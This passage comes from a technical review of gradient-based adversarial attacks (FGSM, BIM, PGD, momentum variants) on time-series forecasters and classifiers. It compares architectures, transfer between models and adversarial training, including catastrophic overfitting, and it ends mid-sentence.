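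These results also show no clear difference between recurrent and convolutional models. In forecasting, two recurrent models, the LSTM and stacked LSTM, had the smallest average increases. But the average across the LSTM, stacked LSTM, GRU and RNN is 0.126, practically the same as the CNN's 0.128.

A more basic problem is that the budget depended on the model. The GRU's average increase was only 35% larger than the LSTM's, so a modest difference in budget could explain it. With equal budgets, the gap might also be larger, or reversed.

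### Comparisons with the same budget for every model

Mode and Hoque attacked their CNN, LSTM and GRU with the same perturbation budget of 0.2 and found the CNN the most sensitive on both datasets. Under BIM, the CNN's RMSE rose by 25.9% on electricity and 35.2% on share prices, about 3 and 6 percentage points more than the next most sensitive model's. The CNN also had the largest increases under FGSM.

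These figures are relative to each model's clean error, but that does not fully explain the result. The LSTM had the lowest clean error on electricity, and the GRU had the lowest on share prices. The CNN had both a higher clean error and a larger percentage increase than the best model on each dataset, so its absolute increase was also larger than that model's.

The CNN was the most sensitive model on both datasets, and network width does not obviously explain this either. Each of the CNN's three layers had 60 units, while each layer of the recurrent models had 100 on electricity and 30 on share prices, so the CNN was narrower in the first case and wider in the second.

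Newer results suggest the opposite. *ADS Guard* (Chaudhari, Xiao and Sun, 2026) examines attacks on models that use temperature, light, carbon dioxide and similar sensor readings to infer whether people are in a building. The paper mainly tests a defence that cleans the sensor data, but it also reports how an LSTM, a GRU, a CNN and two other networks performed without that defence.

All the models received windows of 20 time steps and had the same budget on a given dataset, measured in standard deviations. The iterative attack took five steps with a reach of 1.5 times the budget. Chaudhari and colleagues call it PGD, but it starts from the clean input, so it is BIM. The table gives accuracy for the recurrent and convolutional models:

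| Dataset | Model | Clean | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Occupancy (ε = 0.3) | LSTM | 88.48% | 70.90% | 71.19% |
| | GRU | 90.04% | 69.50% | 71.55% |
| | CNN | 90.41% | 77.57% | 76.70% |
| Room Occupancy (ε = 0.3) | LSTM | 98.67% | 96.91% | 96.85% |
| | GRU | 98.61% | 89.02% | 84.60% |
| | CNN | 97.63% | 95.45% | 95.33% |
| Building59 (ε = 0.2) | LSTM | 65.02% | 37.28% | 37.07% |
| | GRU | 64.77% | 39.03% | 39.42% |
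| | CNN | 57.77% | 36.88% | 35.62% |

The CNN lost the least accuracy on UCI Occupancy and Building59. On Room Occupancy, the LSTM lost slightly less than the CNN, while the GRU lost four to eight times as much as either. The ranking on Building59 again depends on whether we compare accuracy lost or accuracy after the attack, since the CNN was the least accurate model both before and after it.

Accuracy also understates the damage on Room Occupancy, where the room is usually empty. FGSM lowered the LSTM's accuracy by less than two points, but its F1 score fell from 91% to 81%. The F1 score combines the share of "occupied" predictions that are right with the share of occupied periods that the model detects.

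The ranking depends on the dataset. Under both attacks, a transformer lost the least accuracy of the five networks on UCI Occupancy but the most on Room Occupancy. Chaudhari and colleagues fixed the random seeds and give no error bars for these results, so retraining with other seeds could change the order of networks whose accuracy fell by similar amounts.

One architecture can also look more robust than another to gradient-based attacks only because its gradients are harder to use. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) raises this possibility for large forecasting models pretrained on many kinds of series. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert the readings into discrete values, which limits access to the gradient. TimeMoE has a gate that, unlike those in an LSTM, chooses which parts of the network process the input, and this selection may disrupt the gradient.

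The same study also found that larger models tended to be more vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, but size had no consistent effect under gradient-free attacks. In one test with PGD, lengthening the input from 128 to 512 time steps increased the forecasting error more than sevenfold. A fair comparison of recurrent and convolutional models would therefore need similar model sizes, equally long windows, equal budgets, and a gradient-free attack.

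### Does the advantage of iteration depend on the architecture?

Dividing BIM's damage by FGSM's gives a ratio that compares the two attacks without depending directly on how vulnerable the model is overall. A ratio above 1 means BIM did more damage. The table measures damage as the increase in RMSE for forecasters and the drop in accuracy for classifiers.

| Study and dataset | CNN | LSTM | GRU |
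|---|---|---|---|
| Mode and Hoque, electricity | 1.30 | 1.86 | 1.97 |
| Mode and Hoque, share prices | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.21 |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, UCI Occupancy | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, Room Occupancy | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.46 |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, Building59 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Galib and Bashyal, Power Consumption | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Galib and Bashyal, Hurricane | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

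The gap varies much more between studies than between architectures. For the GRU alone, it ranges from 0.27 to 2.21. On the electricity data, iteration helped much more against the LSTM and GRU than against the CNN, but on the share-price data it helped about equally against all three. The CNN was the most sensitive model on both datasets, so overall vulnerability does not predict how much iteration helps.

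On Power Consumption, all seven of Galib and Bashyal's models have values between 0.26 and 0.36, and rounding could account for much of that spread. The models also differ little on the weather datasets, where FGSM and BIM tied for nearly every model. The architecture therefore does not explain why FGSM did so much better than BIM on Power Consumption but not on the weather data.

The results weakly suggest that a single step does more damage than an iterative attack more often on recurrent models than on convolutional ones. In the occupancy experiments, FGSM lowered accuracy more than BIM in three of the six recurrent cases and in none of the three CNN cases. BIM's reach was 1.5 times the budget, so a short reach cannot explain this result, as it could in several earlier studies. In Baronov and colleagues' experiments, the one case in which FGSM changed more predictions than iterated FGSM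 also involved an LSTM.

But the margins in the three occupancy cases were only 0.3, 0.4 and 2.1 points. Among the recurrent and convolutional models, BIM's largest lead (4.4 points) also came from attacking a recurrent model, the GRU on Room Occupancy. Accuracy may miss part of BIM's effect, because BIM can raise the loss further on windows the model already gets wrong.

Luo and colleagues' aircraft detectors add little to this comparison because the researchers did not attack a CNN on the same data. Their LSTM and GRU lost nearly twice as much accuracy under BIM as under FGSM.

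A more direct test would train a recurrent model and a CNN on the same data, then count how many gradient signs change between the clean window and the window FGSM produces. If more signs changed for one type of model, iterative attacks would have more to correct on that type. Averaging the counts over several retrained copies of each model would show whether the difference comes from the architecture or from one particular set of weights.

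## Can one step win when the attacked model is not the one used to craft the input?

FGSM can do more damage than an iterative attack under transfer, where the attacker crafts inputs on one model, the source, and uses them against another, the target. Transfer matters because a real attacker seldom has the target's weights but can often train a similar model. The expectation that iterative attacks are stronger applies only to white-box attacks. The extra steps of BIM and PGD raise the source model's loss, but not necessarily the target's.

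In published tests on time series, BIM usually still beats FGSM after transfer, but often by a smaller margin. FGSM does better on some datasets, and in a 2026 comparison it beat PGD for most pairs of models.

### Why the extra damage may not carry over

Suppose the source model's loss is 1.0 at the clean value, peaks at 1.6 at a change of +0.04 and falls to 1.1 at the edge of the box, +0.1. BIM with small steps stops near the peak, while FGSM overshoots to the edge, so BIM raises this model's loss more. If the target's loss instead rises steadily from 1.0 to 2.0 over the same range, the ranking reverses, with BIM's input giving a loss of 1.4 and FGSM's giving 2.0.

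FGSM has an advantage here because it follows only the slope at the original input, which the two models share, and because it uses the whole perturbation budget. BIM overfits to a detail of the source model that the target lacks.

If the source model is nearly linear and BIM's steps can add up to the full perturbation limit, FGSM and BIM produce the same input, so they do the same damage to any target. How much of the attack transfers depends on how often the two models' gradient signs agree. If they agree on readings that carry 80% of a linear target's total weight, the attack shifts the target's forecast by 60% of the maximum, because the remaining 20% shifts it the other way.

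A weak transferred attack can also improve a forecast, because the direction that increases error can differ between the source and target models. If the source's clean forecast is too high, the attack raises it further. If the target's forecast is 0.03 too low, raising it by 0.02 makes it more accurate, while raising it by 0.10 makes it less accurate.

The idea that single-step attacks transfer better comes from image research. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones.

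### From a ResNet to another convolutional network

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested the series they had crafted on their ResNet against a fully convolutional network (FCN), which was trained on the same data but has no shortcut connections. FGSM lowered the FCN's accuracy by 38.2 percentage points on average and BIM by 42.8. BIM's lead of 4.6 points was statistically significant, but smaller than its lead of almost 13 points on the ResNet.

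In the results for each dataset that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published with their code, the FCN's accuracy was lower under BIM on 63 of the 85 datasets and lower under FGSM on 17, with five ties. On 14 of those 17, BIM had done more damage to the ResNet. The table shows how differently the attacks could transfer:

| Dataset | ResNet, FGSM | ResNet, BIM | FCN, clean | FCN, FGSM | FCN, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
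| Meat | 35.0% | 1.7% | 81.7% | 1.7% | 31.7% |
| wafer | 86.6% | 7.3% | 99.7% | 64.3% | 81.2% |
| Trace | 58.0% | 52.0% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 52.0% |
| ECG5000 | 76.1% | 36.4% | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| GunPoint | 31.3% | 6.7% | 100.0% | 62.0% | 16.0% |

On Meat, the results of FGSM and BIM were almost exactly reversed. On wafer, FGSM did more damage to the FCN than to the ResNet whose gradients it used, as one would expect if the step overshot a peak in the loss that only the ResNet had. BIM's lead on ECG5000, a set of heart recordings, shrank from 40 points to two. But its lead on GunPoint grew from 25 points to 46, so iteration does not always overfit to the model used to craft the input.

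Most of FGSM's 17 wins were narrow, with margins of 3.2 points or less on 12 datasets. On DiatomSizeReduction, one of the five with larger margins, both attacks raised the FCN's accuracy, as they had the ResNet's. It rose from 30.4% to 43.1% under FGSM and to 57.8% under BIM, so FGSM won only by correcting fewer errors. The clear wins are Meat, wafer, Beef and Trace, though Beef's ten-point margin may amount to only three series, since its percentages fit a test set of 30.

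### Between a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU

Mode and Hoque tested every pairing of their three forecasters, with the same budget and step size as in their white-box attacks. BIM raised the target's RMSE more than FGSM in all 12 cases:

| Source → target | Electricity, FGSM | Electricity, BIM | Share price, FGSM | Share price, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → LSTM | +10.2% | +18.7% | +16.9% | +24.1% |
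| CNN → GRU | +10.8% | +18.1% | +16.2% | +23.4% |
| LSTM → CNN | +8.3% | +16.9% | +13.1% | +18.6% |
| LSTM → GRU | +7.5% | +11.2% | +11.1% | +16.4% |
| GRU → CNN | +9.2% | +16.5% | +13.8% | +19.7% |
| GRU → LSTM | +6.6% | +11.7% | +11.6% | +16.3% |

Inputs crafted on the CNN transferred best. They damaged the LSTM more than inputs crafted on the GRU did, and damaged the GRU more than inputs crafted on the LSTM did, even though the two recurrent models are more like each other in design than like the CNN.

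On share prices, FGSM inputs crafted on the CNN raised the LSTM's RMSE more than FGSM inputs crafted on the LSTM itself, which raised it by only 12.9%. The same was true of the GRU. This could not happen with linear forecasters, so these two models must have been far from linear at this budget.

The 12 wins conflict less with the UCR archive results than they appear to, because the 12 pairings involve only two datasets. If BIM does better on about three-quarters of datasets, as it did against the FCN, it will do better on both of two randomly chosen datasets more than half the time. BIM's advantage on share prices also shrank after transfer, from more than twice FGSM's increase in RMSE in the white-box attacks to only 1.4 to 1.5 times. On electricity, its advantage did not shrink consistently.

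The budget may also have favoured BIM, because FGSM's full step of 0.2 was probably often too long for Mode and Hoque's models. Models trained on the same data may share the curvature that makes a long step overshoot, so BIM's smaller steps could help on the target model too.

### Adding momentum

One way to keep an iterative attack from following every detail of the source model is to let it remember earlier gradients. Su and colleagues attribute this method, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), to Dong and colleagues, who proposed it for images in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. At each step, the attacker divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, adds the result to a running total m, and moves each value in the direction of the total's sign:

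mₖ₊₁ = μ · mₖ + g(xₖ) / ‖g(xₖ)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(mₖ₊₁))

The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous gradient total is kept at each step. The method reduces to BIM when μ = 0, and earlier gradients keep their full weight when μ = 1, the value Su and colleagues used.

For example, suppose the scaled gradients for one reading are 0.05, −0.02 and 0.04 in three successive steps. BIM moves the reading up, down and up, so it ends one step above where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.07, so MI-FGSM moves the reading up all three times. Momentum therefore makes an iterative attack more like FGSM, because a brief change in the gradient's sign no longer reverses the reading's direction.

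Su and colleagues compared the three attacks on four forecasters: FreTS, a fully connected network; SegRNN, which is recurrent; TimesNet, which is convolutional; and iTransformer, a transformer. They used each model in turn as the source and tested the inputs on the other three. The table gives the increase in mean squared error on electricity consumption, under their rule that a reading must have the same altered value in every window:

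| Source | On the source: FGSM | On the source: BIM | On the other three: FGSM | On the other three: BIM | On the other three: MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreTS | 8.8% | 8.8% | 5.95% | 6.01% | 5.99% |
| SegRNN | 8.3% | 8.2% | 6.25% | 6.16% | 6.47% |
| TimesNet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 3.76% | 2.09% | 2.78% |
| iTransformer | 8.7% | 5.8% | 1.62% | 0.63% | 1.33% |

The ranking of FGSM and BIM reversed most clearly when TimesNet was the source model. BIM did slightly more damage than FGSM to TimesNet itself, but only a little over half as much as FGSM to the other models. With FreTS and SegRNN as sources, the attacks were about equally damaging, both before and after transfer, as one would expect of nearly linear source models. MI-FGSM transferred better than BIM from TimesNet and iTransformer, but not as well as FGSM.

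FGSM's advantage may come as much from how far it moves each reading as from the direction it chooses. BIM's steps were just large enough in total to reach the limit, so any reading that changed direction ended short of it. Momentum reduces these reversals, so it also lets the attack move readings further.

The rule about shared readings also complicates the comparison. To apply it, Su and colleagues crafted a perturbation for each window, then gave each reading the perturbation from a randomly chosen window containing it. So even the results on the source model partly measure how well perturbations transfer from one window to another.

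In the traffic experiment without this rule, FGSM and BIM nearly doubled TimesNet's error but raised the other models' errors by only 0.17% on average. The FGSM variant based on the absolute error harmed TimesNet's forecasts even more, but slightly improved the other models' forecasts on average. A stronger white-box attack therefore does not necessarily transfer better.

That average includes SegRNN, which oddly became about 3% more accurate under FGSM and BIM. It also became 3.7% more accurate under a search-based attack that barely affected TimesNet, so we can infer little from the improvement about the effect of the number of gradient steps.

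### When the two models are alike

The largest set of pairings comes from Min, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating imperceptible adversarial examples via low-frequency aware transfer attacks*. They trained seven networks to classify batteries into three stages of ageing by their voltage. The networks were an LSTM, a GRU, three convolutional networks (TCN, WDCNN and CNN1D), a fully connected network and a transformer called Informer. All seven classified clean data almost perfectly.

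Min and colleagues scaled each signal to between −1 and 1 and set ε = 0.1. PGD took ten steps of 0.02, which total twice ε, so the short total step length that weakened it in Su and colleagues' experiments cannot explain its results here.

Of the 42 pairings, FGSM did more damage in 26 when the aim was an arbitrary wrong stage. When the aim was a particular wrong stage, such as making a worn battery look healthy, FGSM did more damage in 39. The table gives examples from the first setting, measured by the F1 score averaged over the three stages, where a lower score means more damage:

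| Source → target | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM → GRU | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| GRU → LSTM | 0.328 | 0.026 |
| GRU → WDCNN | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| CNN1D → LSTM | 0.381 | 0.477 |
| CNN1D → Informer | 0.723 | 0.867 |
| TCN → Informer | 0.645 | 0.523 |

When inputs crafted on the LSTM were used against the GRU, or the reverse, PGD was very effective and FGSM far weaker. Both attacks average about 0.62 overall, but excluding these two pairings would raise the averages to about 0.63 for FGSM and 0.65 for PGD.

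Similarity between models could explain this pattern. Extra steps would help when the source and target respond to the same fine details, as in a white-box attack, where the two models are identical. Otherwise, they would add nothing or weaken the attack. But similar design does not guarantee similar responses, since Mode and Hoque's LSTM and GRU were more vulnerable to inputs crafted on the CNN than to inputs crafted on each other.

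An iterative attack can also transfer well if it targets something the models have in common. Min and colleagues' own method, LATA, also takes ten steps, but adds a term to the loss that distorts the slow changes in voltage, which reflect the battery's ageing. In the examples they examined, FGSM and PGD had mainly altered the rapid fluctuations. Of the five attacks compared, LATA did the most damage in 26 pairings in the first setting and 33 in the second. Increasing its steps from 10 to 100 brought small further gains and did not appear to weaken the transfer.

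Results from Su and colleagues' method, MI-TGAM, support the same conclusion. The method combines momentum with gradients summed over all the windows that contain a reading, so no single window determines the direction. On electricity consumption, its inputs raised the other models' error by 7.99% on average, compared with 4.39% for FGSM and 3.72% for BIM, although MI-TGAM took the same ten steps as BIM.

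To separate the effects of direction and distance, an attacker could take BIM's final perturbation, keep the direction of each change, and extend every change to the full budget before testing it on the target. If the extended version did as much damage as FGSM, BIM had transferred poorly because its changes were too small. If it still did less damage, the extra steps had moved the input in a direction that suited only the source model.

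## Why can PGD be harder to recover from than FGSM?

PGD can be harder to recover from if its random starts make its perturbations less predictable than FGSM's. Retraining on FGSM examples can teach a model their pattern without making it resist a new attack. Galib and Bashyal conclude that PGD was the hardest of the three attacks to recover from, but their results show this clearly on only two of six datasets. On the three weather datasets, the largest errors usually remained after BIM.

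### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. For the linear forecaster discussed earlier, the inner maximum of the squared error is exactly (|r| + ε‖w‖₁)², so adversarial training pushes the model towards smaller weights. Neural networks have no such formula, so an attack only approximates the maximum. FGSM approximates it with one gradient computation per example, and PGD with N steps needs N.

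For each combination of the three attacks and seven architectures, Galib and Bashyal trained a new model on the original training data and attacked copies of it, which made 21 retrained models per dataset. The inner maximisation took one step for FGSM and five for BIM and PGD, followed by one weight update.

They don't make clear when they crafted the training examples. They describe combining the original data with perturbed data, which suggests that they attacked the original model once and saved the results. But their min-max description suggests that they attacked the model again after each update.

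### Fixed and fresh examples

Galib and Bashyal then tested each retrained model on "the original perturbed testing data". These appear to be fixed examples, crafted against the model before it was retrained. A fresh attack would use the retrained model's gradients.

A forecaster might predict the next value from two readings, a and b, as 1.2a − 0.2b. If both readings are 0.50 and the true value is 0.49, the error is 0.01. FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes the readings to (0.60, 0.40), which raises the error to 0.15.

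Suppose retraining changes the forecast to 0.5a + 0.5b. The changes in the old attacked window now cancel out, so its error falls back to 0.01. But a fresh FGSM attack raises both readings to 0.60 and produces an error of 0.11. The model has fully recovered from the fixed example, but it has regained only 29% of the accuracy it lost to a fresh attack.

No linear forecaster whose weights add up to 1 can do better than 0.11 against a fresh attack on this window, because raising every reading by 0.1 raises its forecast by 0.1.

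The same limit suggests that the 2023 test used fixed examples. After retraining on FGSM data, the seven temperature forecasters had an RMSE of only 0.03 or 0.04, far below the roughly 0.1 that a fresh attack should cause at the stated budgets. This is not conclusive, because the errors before retraining were already rather small for those budgets.

A test on fixed examples is a transfer test, with the original model as the source and the retrained model as the target. Some of the recovery might therefore have occurred without adversarial training, because the new model's weights differ from the old one's.

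### How much performance returned

Recovery is the share of the lost performance that returns:

recovery = (result after retraining − result under attack) / (clean result − result under attack)

The formula works for both accuracy and RMSE. On Eye State, FGSM reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 82.46% to 58.54%, and retraining raised it to 81.28%, a recovery of 95%. Recovery was 100% for BIM, where retraining raised accuracy from 72.83% to 82.46%, but only 13% for PGD, where accuracy rose from 62.43% to 65.13%.

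An individual model's recovery percentage can be misleading when the attack did little damage. For example, BIM lowered the RNN's accuracy on Eye State by only two percentage points, and retraining lowered it by another seven, which gives a recovery of −350%. The table therefore shows recovery based on the average results of all seven models. Its last column shows how many models had their worst result after retraining under each attack.

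| Dataset | Recovery, FGSM | Recovery, BIM | Recovery, PGD | Worst result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye State | 96% | 90% | 26% | PGD in all 7 |
| Power Consumption | 86% | 75% | 71% | PGD in all 7 |
| Temperature | 82% | 58% | 57% | BIM in 5, ties in 2 |
| Humidity | 49% | 26% | 32% | BIM in 6, tie in 1 |
| Wind Speed | 65% | 42% | 50% | BIM in 5, PGD in 1, tie in 1 |
| Hurricane | 41% | 35% | 35% | BIM in 3, FGSM in 2, PGD in 1, tie in 1 |

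Galib and Bashyal's claim about PGD is based mainly on Eye State, where FGSM and PGD did similar damage but models recovered almost completely from FGSM and hardly at all from PGD. On Power Consumption, the average RMSE after retraining was 0.08 for PGD, 0.06 for FGSM and 0.04 for BIM. Across all 42 combinations of model and dataset, BIM alone left the worst result in 19, PGD alone in 16 and FGSM alone in two.

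Their other claim about attacks, that FGSM is the easiest to recover from, fits the data better. Average recovery was highest for FGSM on all six datasets.

They also report that the LSTM and GRU recovered slightly better than the other models. Based on errors summed across the five forecasting datasets and three attacks, the GRU regained 60% of its lost performance, the CNN 59%, the RNN 55%, the LSTM 54%, and the other three models between 50% and 52%. The GRU did recover the most, but only slightly more than the CNN, and the LSTM ranked fourth of the seven.

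Retraining sometimes made the models perform worse on the PGD examples. On Eye State, the RNN's accuracy on them fell from 66% to 63%, and on Hurricane, the LSTM's RMSE rose from 0.28 to 0.30. Galib and Bashyal do not report how the retrained models performed on clean data, so we can't tell whether these models failed to recover from the attack or became worse at their tasks in general.

### Equal damage, unequal recovery

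FGSM and BIM did almost the same damage on the three weather datasets, but models recovered much better from FGSM. After retraining, the RMSE was higher for BIM than for FGSM in 17 of 21 cases, equal in three and lower in one. On Temperature, for example, the LSTM's RMSE fell from 0.09 to 0.03 after FGSM training and to 0.06 after BIM training.

If the equal damage means the original models were nearly linear, FGSM and BIM probably produced almost identical test inputs, so the difference in recovery must come from retraining. But if Galib and Bashyal had crafted the training examples on the same nearly linear models with the same budget, those examples would have been almost identical too.

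That leaves two likely explanations. The BIM training examples may have had a different budget or step size from the BIM test examples. Or Galib and Bashyal may have recomputed the examples during training, when the model had become less linear and the two attacks no longer produced matching examples.

Chance may also have contributed. After BIM training, the GRU's RMSE was 0.03 on Temperature and 0.06 on Wind Speed. If its identical results before retraining came from a single experiment, then two runs of the same retraining gave errors that differed by a factor of two. Chance alone would be unlikely to favour FGSM in 17 of 18 unequal pairs, though the possible duplicates weaken that evidence.

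### Do random starts make recovery harder?

Galib and Bashyal suggest that PGD's random starts and restarts might make recovery harder, which is plausible in some conditions but not all.

On a linear forecaster, FGSM moves every window in one of two opposite directions, depending on the sign of the residual. A retrained model can recover from all these examples by learning to ignore a single pattern, as the two-reading forecaster did.

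PGD's examples are more varied only if the random start affects where they end up. On a nearly linear model, steps that add up to at least 2ε move every value to an edge of the box, regardless of where it started. The five steps in Galib and Bashyal's training would leave at most about a sixth of the values short of the edge on such a model. Random starts would matter more if the test attacks took fewer than five steps or if the models were strongly curved.

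The damage on Power Consumption was consistent with PGD taking a single short step, which would have left its perturbations largely random. But this explanation did not fit Eye State, where recovery from PGD was worst.

A simple classifier shows how the trace of a random start can limit recovery. Suppose it uses a single reading, which is 0.50 when a person's eyes are open and 0.54 when they are shut, and predicts "shut" for any value above 0.52. With ε = 0.1, FGSM raises every "open" reading to 0.60 and lowers every "shut" reading to 0.44, so every prediction is wrong.

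A flexible model can recover completely by learning that 0.50 and 0.60 mean "open" while 0.44 and 0.54 mean "shut". This gives perfect accuracy on both the clean readings and the fixed attacked ones. But the model is not robust, because a new attack can fool it just by raising an "open" reading from 0.50 to 0.54.

Now suppose PGD attacks the original classifier with a random start and steps that add up to ε. The attacked "open" readings end between 0.50 and 0.60, and the "shut" readings between 0.44 and 0.54. About 20% of each group end up between 0.50 and 0.54, where no model can tell them apart, so even the best retrained model would be at most 90% accurate on these attacked readings. If the steps added up to 2ε, PGD would produce the same two values as FGSM, and recovery would be just as easy.

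Restarting PGD several times and keeping the most damaging run makes the test examples more damaging to the original model, but not necessarily to a retrained one. If that run usually ends near the same corner of the box of allowed perturbations, restarts even make the examples more uniform and so easier to learn.

### Label leaking

In the example above, the attacked reading reveals the true label because FGSM used that label to choose the direction. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin et al., 2016) calls this label leaking and reports that image classifiers trained on FGSM examples could become much more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones.

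They report that the effect disappeared when attacks did not use the true label, and they advise against evaluating robustness with FGSM or other methods that use it. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation. Its experiments showed the same effect without true labels, and it argues that the effect is a natural result of training on one-step examples.

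FGSM can leak information about the true value in forecasting in a similar way, because its direction depends on whether the original forecast was too high or too low. A retrained model can use the direction of the perturbation to infer whether the true value lies above or below that forecast. PGD leaks less of this information when random starts reverse the sign of the residual.

Some of Galib and Bashyal's results are compatible with leaking. On Eye State, the retrained CNN and ConvLSTM were respectively one and two percentage points more accurate on FGSM examples than the original models had been on clean data. But retraining may have produced better classifiers overall. Testing the retrained models on clean data would help distinguish this from leaking.

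### Catastrophic overfitting

A model trained on one-step attacks can resist FGSM and still fail almost completely against PGD. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 (about 0.03 on a 0–1 scale). They then attacked the models with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
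|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of ε | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Adding random starts to FGSM training raised robustness from none to nearly the level PGD training gave. Wong and colleagues suggest that training examples need to cover the whole box of allowed changes. Ordinary FGSM changes each value by exactly ε or not at all, so the model never learns to handle changes in between. A random start followed by a step of 2ε also puts every value at the edge of the box, and training with it failed too.

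These results complicate Galib and Bashyal's explanation. Random starts may make a fixed set of attacked inputs harder to classify, but using them in training helped models resist new attacks. An attack that is hard to recover from could therefore be better to train on.

The failure is sudden. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a network's accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed around the 13th pass through the training data, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped. The paper describes this as overfitting to FGSM, the weaker attack, rather than to the training data.

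*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this to gradient masking, in which training makes the model's gradients useless to FGSM. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had found a similar effect in models trained on one-step attacks. Their decision surface curved sharply near the data, which weakened one-step attacks, but multi-step attacks still worked.

A random start does not always prevent the collapse. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that training with random-start FGSM still failed at larger budgets. In its experiments, training already failed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the budget at which Wong and colleagues had succeeded. Wong and colleagues also warn that the learning-rate schedule and the length of training can make a model fail.

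GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, prevents the collapse by penalising differences between the gradients at nearby inputs, which keeps the loss close to linear. It takes about three times as much computation as FGSM training. De Jorge and colleagues propose N-FGSM, which needs less computation than GradAlign. It adds random noise of up to 2ε to each value, takes a step of ε and does not clip the result. In their tests, models trained with N-FGSM were at least as robust as those trained with GradAlign.

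N-FGSM succeeds even though it makes perturbations larger, which counts against the GradAlign study's view that random starts help mainly by making them smaller. Models trained with N-FGSM or GradAlign had a smooth loss, which may matter more than perturbation size. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) still describes the mechanism as inadequately explained.

Catastrophic overfitting cannot directly explain why recovery from PGD was poor in the 2023 study, because those models were trained on PGD examples. It does cast doubt on the good recovery from FGSM. Galib and Bashyal report only one result for each retrained model, apparently for the same kind of attack it was trained on. A model that had recovered 96% of its accuracy under FGSM might have had no resistance to PGD.

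### Time-series classifiers trained on FGSM examples

In *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2021) tested FGSM-trained models on both FGSM and BIM. They started with ResNets trained by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues and used the 54 UCR datasets with more than two labels. With ε = 0.1, they crafted one FGSM example for each training series, then trained each network further on the clean and attacked data together. The BIM attack used in testing took ten steps of size ε/2.

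They conclude that FGSM training defends against both attacks. On average it does, but the results vary widely:

| Dataset | Clean, before | FGSM, before | BIM, before | FGSM, after | BIM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 83.5% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| OSULeaf | 97.9% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 80.2% |
| StarLightCurves | 97.2% | 58.8% | 57.7% | 97.7% | 77.6% |
| OliveOil | 86.7% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 30.0% |
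| Adiac | 83.1% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 67.0% | 14.1% |
| Meat | 98.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| Mean of all 54 | 80.2% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 70.8% | 55.6% |

The averages correspond to a recovery of 81% for FGSM and 62% for BIM. After retraining, accuracy under the two attacks differed by less than five percentage points on 20 datasets, and was at least 20 points lower under BIM on 16 others. The network for Meat looks like a case of catastrophic overfitting, since its accuracy was 100% under FGSM and almost zero under BIM.

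But it probably has a different cause. Rathore and colleagues crafted their training examples in advance, on the original network. In catastrophic overfitting, a network weakens the attack by distorting its own gradients, but this distortion cannot change examples that already exist. The network for Meat more likely learned the specific pattern of the FGSM examples, which BIM's examples did not share.

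The test examples were probably fixed as well, since Rathore and colleagues write that they used the original models to generate the adversarial samples in all relevant experiments. If so, the good results under BIM show that learning to handle one set of old perturbations often helps with another, but not that a new BIM attack would fail.

Near-linearity could explain some of this success, because FGSM and BIM produce similar examples on a nearly linear network. On CBF and synthetic_control, the two attacks did almost equal damage before retraining, and accuracy was the same under both afterwards. But equal accuracy does not guarantee that the attacked series were alike. On StarLightCurves, accuracy was about 58% under both attacks before retraining, but 20 points lower under BIM than under FGSM afterwards.

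A small budget could also help, because the loss is closer to linear within a small box, and one-step training of image models fails mainly at larger budgets. But the table covers only ε = 0.1. Rathore and colleagues varied the budget for ECG5000 and found that training with a large ε also protected against attacks with a smaller one. They do not report whether FGSM-trained networks began to fail against BIM above a certain budget, which would be the more useful comparison.

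Label leaking may have contributed too, because Rathore and colleagues' attacks used the true labels. On 13 datasets, the retrained network was more accurate on FGSM examples than the original had been on clean data. The largest gain was on DiatomSizeReduction, from 30.1% on clean data to 92.2% on FGSM examples. But accuracy also rose to 89.9% on BIM examples, so most of the gain probably came from training a poor classifier for longer.

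### More recent results on time series

Krishan and colleagues retrained their forecasters on attacked data with several budgets and, unlike most of the other studies, reported the error on clean data afterwards:

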